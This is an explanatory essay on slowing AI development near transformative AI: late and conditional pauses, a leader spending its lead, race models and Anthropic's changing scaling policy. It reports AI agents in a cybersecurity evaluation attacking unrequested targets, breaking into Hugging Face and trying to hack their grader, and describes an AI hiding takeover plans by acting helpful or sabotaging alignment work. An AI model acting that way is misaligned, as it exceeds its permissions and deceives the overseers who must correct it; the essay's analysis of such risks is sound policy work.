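# Buying time just before transformative AI: spending a lead, conditional pauses and late slowdowns

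## Why slow down late rather than now

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many researchers who expect it soon also fear it, because nobody yet has a dependable way to align an AI system, meaning to make it pursue the aims its developers intend. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who is among the more worried, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Some people who share the fear would let development continue for now and focus on lengthening crunch time, the short period just before transformative AI arrives, when decisions about safety matter most.

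A pause is a halt to training or deploying more capable models, either for a set time or until some condition holds. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities, with developers still training better models but taking longer over each step. A conditional commitment is a promise of the form "if a model has capability X, we stop unless safeguard Y is in place". A company gives up almost nothing when it makes the promise, which may never lead to a pause. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a well-known example in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

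There are three main proposals for slowing down late. A careful leading developer could spend its lead on safety work, where its lead is the time it could pause before its nearest rival caught up. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, could promise in advance to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. Governments and companies could also agree on rules that slow all frontier development once the danger is near. All three proposals assume that a month of delay is worth more just before transformative AI than now.

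### The 2023 pause debate

That assumption took shape in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter, signed by thousands of people, asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Later that year, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on pausing among people who already thought AI was dangerous. According to Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), the organisers could not find a participant to defend the six-month pause the letter had requested.

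Most participants thought companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause would change little. It might even leave the world worse off. Chips would keep improving during the pause, and when it ended every company would rush to use six months of hardware improvements at once. This problem, called compute overhang, would turn gradual progress into a sudden jump, leaving less chance to find faults in weaker systems first. A pause would also bind the companies and countries that care most about safety while the others caught up.

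*Pause For Thought* gave the name "surgical pause" to a version that tries to keep the benefit and avoid these drawbacks. It specifies the pause's timing and length, which the letter left open. The pause should come just before dangerous AI and last about as long as the lead. If China is two years behind, the West can stop for just under two years and still arrive first. A leading company could do this without a treaty or any agreement with its rivals, though an agreement would allow a longer pause.

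The argument for slowing down late that has held up best is that alignment researchers learn more from models that resemble the dangerous ones. Nora Belrose, who opposed any pause, argued in the debate that theoretical work from before capable models existed had led the field into dead ends that still confuse it. Daniel Filan objected that Belrose's main example, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, got some things right and even described something like the direction of modern research. Even on Filan's account, though, early theory is a poor substitute for a system one can test. Alexander (2026) makes an extreme version of the argument in *Against SURA*, saying that companies that take alignment seriously should hold their lead until they have models on the edge of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), then use those models for their alignment research. Alexander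 calls this dangerous and recommends it only as a fallback if nobody achieves a global pause.

The time available for a pause is also limited, since a developer with a six-month lead can use those six months only once. Political patience is limited too, and supporters of conditional pauses expected more people to be willing to stop, and to stay stopped, later on, when the evidence of danger would be clearer. They also thought the condition itself would win support, since most people can accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and such a rule would not require anyone to give up what they are already doing. One proposed version would have required a developer to stop once its model could do 80% of the tasks needed to copy itself and survive on its own, with 80% reliability.

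The overhang argument for waiting is weaker than it first looks, because overhang counts heavily against a long pause but only slightly against a short one, whenever the pause comes. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. At a halving time of two and a half years, a six-month pause ends with about 15% more computing power per dollar, and a ten-year pause ends with 16 times as much. New algorithms and data centres would add to the overhang in both cases. Chips and ideas also accumulate during a late pause, and the jump at its end starts from more dangerous models. In 2023 some supporters of late pauses argued that less would accumulate because progress would have slowed by the time of the pause, but by autumn 2026 the head of Anthropic was reporting the opposite.

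### What changed by September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not support a pause in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that it was unclear then what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares slowing down to study their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers spent that time on alignment.

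Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build its own successors, and that this progress could exceed people's ability to understand and control it.

The other is an incident in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.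 The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. Similar but milder incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

These reasons support slowing down in 2026, but they also limit how long waiting makes sense. If today's models are already good enough to study, we already have the main benefit of waiting. And if AI research is speeding itself up, each further month covers more of the remaining distance to transformative AI than the last. Amodei nevertheless asks for pacing and rejects a halt. In a second essay in November, which Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian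 states might then build the technology first.

### The case against waiting

*Pause For Thought* admitted an obvious weakness of the surgical pause, which is that nobody may know when dangerous AI is about to arrive or how large the lead is. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares this to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. In this comparison, Amodei's plan is to slow to 50 km/h. Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, replies "You need to stop the car!" and revises the 50 to 85 km/h because the waiting period Anthropic had offered as a first step was so short.

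Some of the best evidence that developers struggle to tell how dangerous their models are comes from Holden Karnofsky, who opposes one developer stopping alone. He helped devise responsible scaling policies, in which developers tie their safeguards to their models' capabilities, and later joined Anthropic to work on its own policy. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter protections, chiefly against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-funded randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) concludes that it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that a model would visibly cross. He expects developers to spend a long time in a wide "grey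 zone" instead.

Karnofsky starts from the same uncertainty as Häggström but draws the opposite conclusion. A company that stopped alone inside the grey zone would probably seem to be raising a false alarm, and people might take the next alarm less seriously. Supporters of the surgical pause would instead set the trigger well before any plausible danger point. That helps, but it uses up the lead on weaker models, and a cautious enough trigger turns a late pause into an early one. Häggström's comparison also involves only one car. When several developers are racing, one can stop and still be destroyed along with everyone else. Häggström accepts this but holds, as a moral principle, that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance of delay regardless of what rivals do. That principle leaves open how much time a solitary stop would gain.

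How much the two camps disagree also depends on how close transformative AI is. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests early 2028 as a median date for superintelligence if nobody intervenes. On that timeline, if the leading company fails to solve alignment along the way, there is a substantial chance that avoiding catastrophe would require aggressive pacing or a pause within 6 to 12 months. Someone who accepts that forecast can hold the 2023 view that a pause should come late and still want one by the end of 2027.

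Money also makes waiting riskier, because a company that promises to stop at some future model gives up only revenue it does not yet have, while stopping after the model is built means giving up real customers. Anthropic's record fits this pattern, although one company is thin evidence. Its leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing its next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the matching security ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. In February 2026 the company withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally. Karnofsky describes the change as fixing a design flaw and denies that it was a response to any new danger.

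A critic commenting on that post argued that a short pause at some point in the previous few years would have achieved little in itself but would have made later pauses much more likely. Karnofsky (2023) had made a similar argument in *We're Not Ready*, suggesting with "very low confidence" that even a weakly enforced ban could do good through the signal it sent abroad. In 2026 Karnofsky replied to the critic that there had been almost no political appetite for slowing AI immediately, and saw this as a stronger lesson against campaigns to pause now than against conditional promises. The history of nuclear testing partly supports the critic. The three nuclear powers of the day suspended tests in 1958, resumed them in 1961 and signed a partial ban in 1963. The failed moratorium did not prevent a lasting agreement, but it is harder to tell whether it helped, because the Cuban missile crisis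 came in between.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the proposed late slowdowns are far too short. Lifland, writing for the group, says that making the risk very small would take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. The American lead over China is much shorter than that. The group therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then push hard for an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing. *Stop AI Now*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, warns that a pause by one country "expires" after months or a few years, with no assurance that anyone will have worked out what they needed to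 by then. The warning is about pauses in general, but it applies fully to a late pause that lasts only as long as a lead.

An early pause does not have to be open-ended, however. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which one frontier developer unilaterally stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if the pause does not lead others to stop. The developer would lose some of its lead, but it would learn whether its rivals were willing to follow, which is now mostly guesswork.

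### The fear that a pause would never end

Others worry that a pause would last too long. According to *Pause For Thought*, Matthew Barnett argued in the 2023 debate that a pause could easily last longer than its planners intended. He cited temporary moratoria that became permanent, including the one on above-ground nuclear tests. Similarly, Germany's government announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the country later closed all its nuclear plants.

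A newer form of the worry is about investment. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that steadily improving chips and rapidly growing spending are the only two basic forces pushing AI forward. Because the spending depends on momentum and market sentiment, wolajacy thinks a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long collapse of funding and interest. Humanity might then never build superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

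In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, thinks there is little risk of not restarting AI development for an extremely long time after a pause. The worry reminds Grace of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. Grace argues that people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe, and that the stakes of regulating too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating too little.

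The German case counts somewhat against Grace, since a rich country did give up a useful technology and has not gone back. But other countries kept their reactors, and an AI ban would have to hold everywhere to be permanent. Wolajacy's own account also gives a reason to expect a restart, since chips would keep getting cheaper during a funding collapse until training a powerful model no longer required boom-level funding. Most participants in the 2023 debate expected any pause to be temporary for much the same reason. *Pause For Thought* started from a forecast that transformative AI would arrive in 2040 and found that even drastic limits on computing would not delay it beyond 2070. A thirty-year delay would still be a heavy loss for anyone who might otherwise have lived to see the benefits.

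The campaign group PauseAI proposes stating in advance when development may resume. Its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* sets the condition as a good enough consensus that people know how to build aligned AI, however powerful it is. That condition is very hard to meet, so it could keep a pause in place for decades without anyone intending it. A late pause that uses up a leader's lead carries less of this risk, because a rival catching up puts pressure on the leader to end it.

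### Where the two sides part

One disagreement is about whether people would recognize when to slow down. Those who would wait need a warning sign that appears before the danger does and is clear enough to act on. The Hugging Face incident was arguably such a sign, since it was public, alarming and nearly harmless. But it didn't show how close the danger was, and people who had watched the same events then recommended everything from a short delay between models to an immediate stop.

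The other disagreement is about political will. Supporters of late pauses were right that it would grow as the danger became easier to see. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* was written by an early advocate of pausing who had grown more wary of it, but who by August 2026 thought a pause or slowdown "pretty likely", chiefly because of the Hugging Face break-in. Yet Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop alone only months earlier, so support for a general slowdown can rise while a single company's willingness to stop alone falls. It may take new incidents to move governments. Jurkovic recommends lobbying Washington for a pause only if an incident roughly ten times as severe as the break-in happens within six months. Waiting for stronger political will may therefore mean waiting for a worse accident and hoping people can recover from it.

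## A careful leader that spends its lead on safety

Holden Karnofsky developed the fullest case for this proposal over several years, and his position changed along the way. Since 2025 he has worked at Anthropic, one of the companies the proposal concerns, and his wife is its president and a co-founder. He discloses these ties, which give him a large financial stake in the company's success.

### Racing through a minefield

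Karnofsky's argument starts with a company that is close to building transformative AI and cannot tell whether the AI is safe. The company may cause a catastrophe if it hurries, but someone less careful may build it first if the company waits. Karnofsky compares this to a race through a minefield where one mine endangers every runner.

A careful company that drops out of AI development leaves the most powerful systems to less careful companies. Karnofsky therefore wants careful developers to move fast enough that nobody else's AI can overpower theirs, but slowly enough to avoid causing a disaster themselves. A lead makes this easier, because a company that is months ahead can put its money, its best people and its AI systems into safety research and still be in front afterwards.

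Karnofsky (2022), in *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, follows an imaginary company called Magma through three phases. In the first, Magma believes it is close to transformative AI but does not yet trust its systems. It works mainly on alignment, but also improves its security so that nobody can steal its models, explores deals with rivals to ease the race, and publishes evidence about how real the danger is and which alignment methods work.

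The second phase begins once Magma has a system that is both powerful and reliably aligned, while less careful developers might still release dangerous ones. Magma uses its system for defence, offers its alignment methods to others and keeps improving its AI to stay ahead. A separate organisation, which could be anything from a non-profit to an international agency, tracks dangerous projects and may need to ask governments to shut them down. In the last phase, the risk from misaligned AI is low everywhere, and the main danger is people misusing aligned AI.

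This sequence limits how much of its lead Magma can spend. If Magma spent its whole lead on alignment in the first phase, it would have a safe system but much less power to deal with other developers' systems.

Karnofsky hopes that AI labour will make a small lead grow. In an interview (Wiblin and Harris 2023, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*), he suggested that a company with roughly human-level AI could run huge numbers of copies on alignment research and might get the equivalent of thousands of years of human work in a few months. The same systems could find security holes, demonstrate dangers and help monitor other projects, so the careful side's advantage would compound. Karnofsky admitted that there was "a lot to hate about this idea", because it postpones the problem until everything is moving very fast and then gives it to systems that nobody trusts. The plan also fails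 if those systems are able and willing to sabotage the work.

### What a lead buys in a simple race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a small mathematical model of this basic logic in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, the probability that its AI turns out safe. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

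Suppose everyone can see that the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so winning is worth less than s − Δ to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses

s = Δ/e

or 1 if the gap is larger than e. With a gap of 0.2 and an e of 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. Doubling the gap to 0.4 raises the safety level to 0.5, and so does halving e to 0.4. A leader can therefore gain as much from friendlier rivals as from a longer lead.

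Nobody can measure real capability and safety on one scale, so these numbers are only illustrations. The model also assumes that every team fears a disaster, which Karnofsky disputed about the real race in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said many developers do not want to slow down at all, because they do not believe in the risks or perhaps do not care, and he rejected the common view that everyone would like to slow down but nobody dares to go first. He thought these developers would be pleased if Anthropic dropped out and would find it easier to recruit. He expected only a slight slowdown even if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies.

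A second team that sees no danger changes the result of the race model. It will skip safety whenever that lets it win, so the leader's safety level cannot exceed the gap between the teams. With a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety level falls from 0.25 to 0.2. Making the teams friendlier no longer helps unless they stop caring who wins.

Karnofsky responded by looking for safety measures cheap enough that rivals would copy them anyway. He compared this to solar power, which needed heavy research spending before it could compete with coal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, may be an example. It spread through the whole industry, though some people argue that it spread because it made products more useful and that it did little for safety. Anthropic has also developed Constitutional Classifiers, which make it much harder to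 trick a model into giving dangerous help, and Karnofsky hoped that such tools would become cheap enough for other companies to adopt.

A company can do safety work without pausing AI development. It needs to stay near the frontier, where it has powerful models to study and other companies pay attention to what it does. Karnofsky still thought that getting the risk very low would require government rules that applied to everyone.

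Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorted the possibilities by how much time there is and who is willing to use it. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes four situations:

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | Perhaps ten years |
| B | The US government, which makes a longer American lead a top priority | One to three years |
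| C | The leading company, without much government help | Much of a lead of two to nine months |
| D | A small group of employees at a leading company that will not spend its lead | Little or no extra time |

Magma is closest to Plan C. Karnofsky's 2025 advice would also be useful under Plan D, since a small group of employees can develop a safety measure that needs few resources even if their company refuses to slow down.

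### How large the leads are in late 2026

The size of the United States' lead over China in AI depends on what one measures. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) puts the American lead in AI research and development at a few months. Parrack argues that computing power is the more important advantage, and that the United States has about nine times as much of it as China.

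With more computing power, a company can run more experiments and more AI researchers, though doubling it does not double the speed of research. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart and could therefore do research about 1.9 times as fast with equally capable models. The United States could use part of its lead to improve safety and security, then match China's research speed with a fraction of its own computing power. It could also use twice as much computing power for research as China does and put the rest into safety and security.

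A developer's lead may be longer than the number of months its rival is behind, because a slower rival needs more than six months to cover what took the leader six months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models AI agreements between countries, assumes that the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up. In the model, this advantage shrinks even if both sides keep to a pause, and after 24 months a follower that broke the agreement would need less than six months to catch up. These figures depend on assumptions about the two sides, so they do not show how long China would actually take.

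Theft could erase the lead much faster. Parrack says the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal the models or the methods behind them, and that frontier developers are not on course to protect themselves against a state. Any plan to spend a lead would therefore have to start security work early.

The national advantage also does little for a single company that wants to pause. Its nearest rival is probably another American company, which may have similar computing power and can buy the same chips. Outsiders cannot measure the gap between the two well, because companies do not release their strongest models immediately. In the 2025 interview, Rob Wiblin referred to perhaps five top companies, and Karnofsky said he did not know whether Anthropic would still be at the frontier in a few years. Greenblatt's figure of two to nine months is a planning assumption about how far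 a careful leader would be ahead of companies less willing to spend time on safety. If the two or three leading companies paused together, what would matter is their lead over the first company outside the agreement, which might be much longer than any one company's lead.

### Whether a leader would stop

Karnofsky acknowledged in 2022 that developers could easily convince themselves that their own systems were safer than everyone else's and that they should go ahead. When a reader asked how a leading company would know when to switch from building better models to making them safe, he replied that people who constantly think about the risks should in theory be able to decide sensibly, but that in practice a lot of work remained on safety standards and other preparations.

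Karnofsky gave a more specific answer in 2025, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic. He said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he was unsure what the AI wanted, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve. Announcing one might persuade governments and rivals to act, or people might just laugh at the company and carry on.

The concrete signs of danger that Karnofsky wanted may never appear. In the same interview, he said the best strategy for an AI planning to take over might be to do nothing suspicious, stay helpful and wait for people to put it in charge. A company facing an AI like that would have to decide whether to slow down without those signs, and its decision would depend on a guess about its rivals. Anthropic's current policy includes a promise to delay if the company is in the lead, but Anthropic would still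 have to judge when the promise applied.

Scott Alexander and Geoffrey Irving disagree about whether a company should stop before it knows what its rivals will do. Alexander opposes the view that careful companies must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them, which he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Alexander's argument that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's chance of survival depends on having a good fallback, which would be lost if the careful companies had already left the race.

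In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes how the fallback would end. The careful companies widen their lead, agree among themselves to pause, make one AI as safe as possible, and release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. Buterin objects that this is functionally the same as racing because you believe your own side is good. Reckless companies can make the same argument, and outsiders can hardly tell them from careful ones until the pause begins.

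In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says that, rather than race, he would prefer a mutual pause that includes governments or, failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that those companies might not reach an agreement. That is a serious weakness, because they would have to negotiate just when they had the most to lose by stopping.

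Irving thinks Alexander chose an easy target and ignored the trial pause, in which a company stops but resumes if no others follow. Irving argues that one company can define its own pause in terms of its existing teams and projects, which is far easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals. He also doubts that companies would find it easier to promise to stop if others stop, because such a promise requires them to act on ambiguous evidence about other companies' intentions, which they tend not to do.

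Irving's version still has this problem. A company that has stopped must decide whether its rivals are following, and each week of lost business gives it a reason to conclude that they are not. But by then it will have paused and its rivals will have had to respond, whereas a company that waits for an agreement may never stop. Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that the world should prepare for a global pause to fail, but he expects that reasonable pressure on companies to stop would help even if it does.

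A company could also run a short trial without losing its place at the frontier. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A frontier developer that can absorb such delays can probably also absorb a deliberate delay of a few weeks to find out whether anyone will follow.

### Whether extra time makes AI safer

Extra time helps only if researchers use it to learn something. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how much difference safety research could make. He assumes that AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating programming to outperforming top human experts, while a developer puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Gan sets the chance that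 people permanently lose control of AI on this path at 75%, a figure he takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

Training a more capable model is risky however slowly it happens, and having a dangerous model in the world adds risk every month. Slowing down leaves the first risk unchanged and prolongs the second, so a slowdown in which nobody learned anything would increase the total risk. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both risks from then on, which makes early research especially valuable.

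In Gan's main result, the developer moves computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. In both cases, the extra safety research roughly halves the cumulative hazard H, which is the monthly risks added together. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) converts H into a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of about 1.39, and 51% to about 0.71.

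None of that improvement comes from delay, because capability research keeps its share of computing power and every new capability arrives on its original date. Of the rules Gan tested that also slow capability research, the best lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one further percentage point for the same loss to customers. His main result is therefore better evidence for giving safety work more computing power than for giving it more time.

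However, Gan finds that slowing down by cutting capability research becomes the cheaper way to fund safety once that research uses more than about 64% of computing power. One frontier developer's 2026 accounts indicate that at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan takes this to mean that the developer is above that level.

Gan's assumptions also suggest that a leader should slow down before it stops completely. He assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of computing power, so a developer that moves half its research computing power to safety keeps about 71% of its speed. If its rival progresses steadily at the leader's original pace, a six-month lead would last about 20 months. Safety researchers would also get more computing power in total, because half of it for 20 months is more than all of it for six. But the developer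 would keep building more dangerous models in the meantime, and progress near transformative AI is unlikely to be steady.

All these results depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* states that nobody has measured this. Gan likewise describes his percentages as scenarios based on judgements about risk, not estimates of the real chance of catastrophe.

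Karnofsky's automated researchers might get more safety work done in each month of the lead. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that much alignment work now had clear goals and measurable results. For example, researchers can train a model to be deceptive, then test whether they can detect or correct the deception. AI agents could quickly try many methods on such problems.

A leader pausing just before transformative AI would also need to find failures that nobody had deliberately introduced, in more capable models that might be hiding them. No simple test would show that every failure had been found, so people would still have to judge the agents' answers.

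Even with thousands of years' worth of AI labour, a few human experts could therefore still have to decide which problems matter and which answers to trust, and a pause of a few months gives them only that long to do it. Lifland explains that the AI Futures Project's view that alignment is more than a year or two away already allows for AI systems speeding up the research. Companies can test part of this before crunch time by giving AI agents alignment problems whose answers are known to the experts but not to the agents, then checking how often the agents find them and how long people take to verify the work.

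## Promises to pause when a danger threshold is reached

If a leading company waits until the last months to decide whether to slow down, it will be deciding when it has the most to lose by stopping. By making a conditional commitment, the company tries to settle that decision earlier.

### How the promise works

A conditional commitment needs a capability threshold, a test for it, a required safeguard and a halt if the safeguard is missing. Anthropic's rule about chemical and biological weapons is an example. The threshold is a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Staff test new models to see how close they are to that threshold. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests and security that makes the model hard to steal. In early versions of its policy, Anthropic promised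 not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

The test has to give warning early because models keep improving between tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy therefore called for tests every three months and a safety margin, so that a model would trigger the warning while it was still about a sixfold scale-up short of the threshold.

### The case made in 2023

In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is today could still agree on what would justify stopping. He hoped this wider agreement would lead to well-enforced regulation.

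Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked on the idea, made a similar case in *Thoughts on Responsible Scaling Policies and Regulation* (2023). He thought a long, well-enforced global pause would reduce the risk further, but that the world was not united enough to attempt one. He argued that voluntary policies could make companies prepare sooner and give lawmakers something to build on. He did not regard them as a substitute for regulation, because some companies would never adopt them and nobody would properly supervise those that did.

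A promise by one company also does nothing to stop the others. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses the related research and notifies the other developers, who pause theirs too. They study the capability, put precautions in place and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. Companies could do this voluntarily, under a contract, at the direction of a shared auditor, or because a law requires it. But an agreement among competitors to stop work might break antitrust law.

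METR, which developed responsible scaling policies with Karnofsky, suggested an escape clause for companies with careless rivals. As *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recounts, a company could keep building more capable models if it believed that the risks from other developers were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. It would also have to keep working with governments on limits for every developer, including itself.

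### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic loosened the more precise parts of its policy first. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates, because the science of testing was too immature to support an exact figure. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, having found that the shorter schedule left too little time to improve the tests. It stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards.

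In May 2025, the month it switched on its stricter protections, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers its security had to withstand, leaving out all sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger from weapons came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and much less from the few employees able to steal the model. Each change had a plausible reason, and none removed the promise not to proceed without adequate safeguards. But Anthropic was also choosing the threshold, the test and the standard for passing.

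The tests were also getting harder to interpret. In a note of February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for doing AI research, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later and dropped the unilateral commitment. Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, since the overall danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

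Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Only the recommendations describe what it would take to keep the risk low, and the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The new rules partly resemble METR's escape clause. If Anthropic judges that the risk from the industry's AI is high, and goes ahead partly because its rivals would anyway, it must publish its reasoning, including how it compares with competitors and what it has done to get regulation. If the argument about rivals plays a major role, the decision must be approved by both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Unlike METR's clause, the rules do not require Anthropic to exhaust the alternatives first.

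### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. He wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, test practices that regulators could later require, and build agreement about the risks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he allows that a few developers far ahead of everyone else might have slowed down somewhat because of such policies, but the plan did not depend on it. METR's escape clause supports his account, since it shows that in 2023 the policies' promoters already expected that a careful company might have to carry on.

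Karnofsky's best evidence that the old policy worked is the resistance of Anthropic's models to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to give forbidden help. The policy led researchers to prioritize filters called Constitutional Classifiers and got many departments to cooperate. Engineers had to build the filters into every product, other staff had to handle complaints about harmless requests that the filters blocked, and partner companies had to run the same filters. He believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without a very similar policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

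The effect on security was more mixed. Anthropic put a lot of work into limiting how fast data could leave its systems, which makes a large model harder to steal. Karnofsky worries that this drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard required protection against their own technically skilled colleagues.

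The next level was far more demanding, because people generally understood it to require protection against government hackers. Karnofsky thought that reaching it in time could mean pausing for years, which was a main reason for abandoning the promise. He saw the earlier work lose its urgency. Staff could gamble on long shots, or improve security bit by bit and hope that the threshold stayed far away. The policy also distorted how they assessed risk, since admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would have had consequences that Karnofsky thought terrible for the company and the world.

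A pause might still have been worthwhile if it made other people take notice, but Karnofsky doubted that it would if capability tests were inconclusive. He also argues that the leader in a race can most credibly propose a draw, so a company that stops and falls behind may have less influence on any agreement. He can imagine cases where a company should stop even if others do not, but he does not trust himself to write a rule for them in advance.

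He now prefers public goals that are ambitious but achievable. Some early evidence supports this approach. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks with its own methods at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal in October, almost three months early, with no threat of a halt. However, Anthropic already had "moderate confidence" of reaching the goal when it chose it, and it judged the result itself. A company can also meet every goal of this kind and still be unprepared for its next model.

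### What people thought Anthropic had promised

Many people had understood the old policy as a binding promise. One critic, commenting on Karnofsky's post, recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees compared the policy to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The employees contrasted it with vaguer assurances about not speeding up AI, and told the critic to hold Anthropic to it. Another critic said the change broke a promise that people had relied on when choosing where to work.

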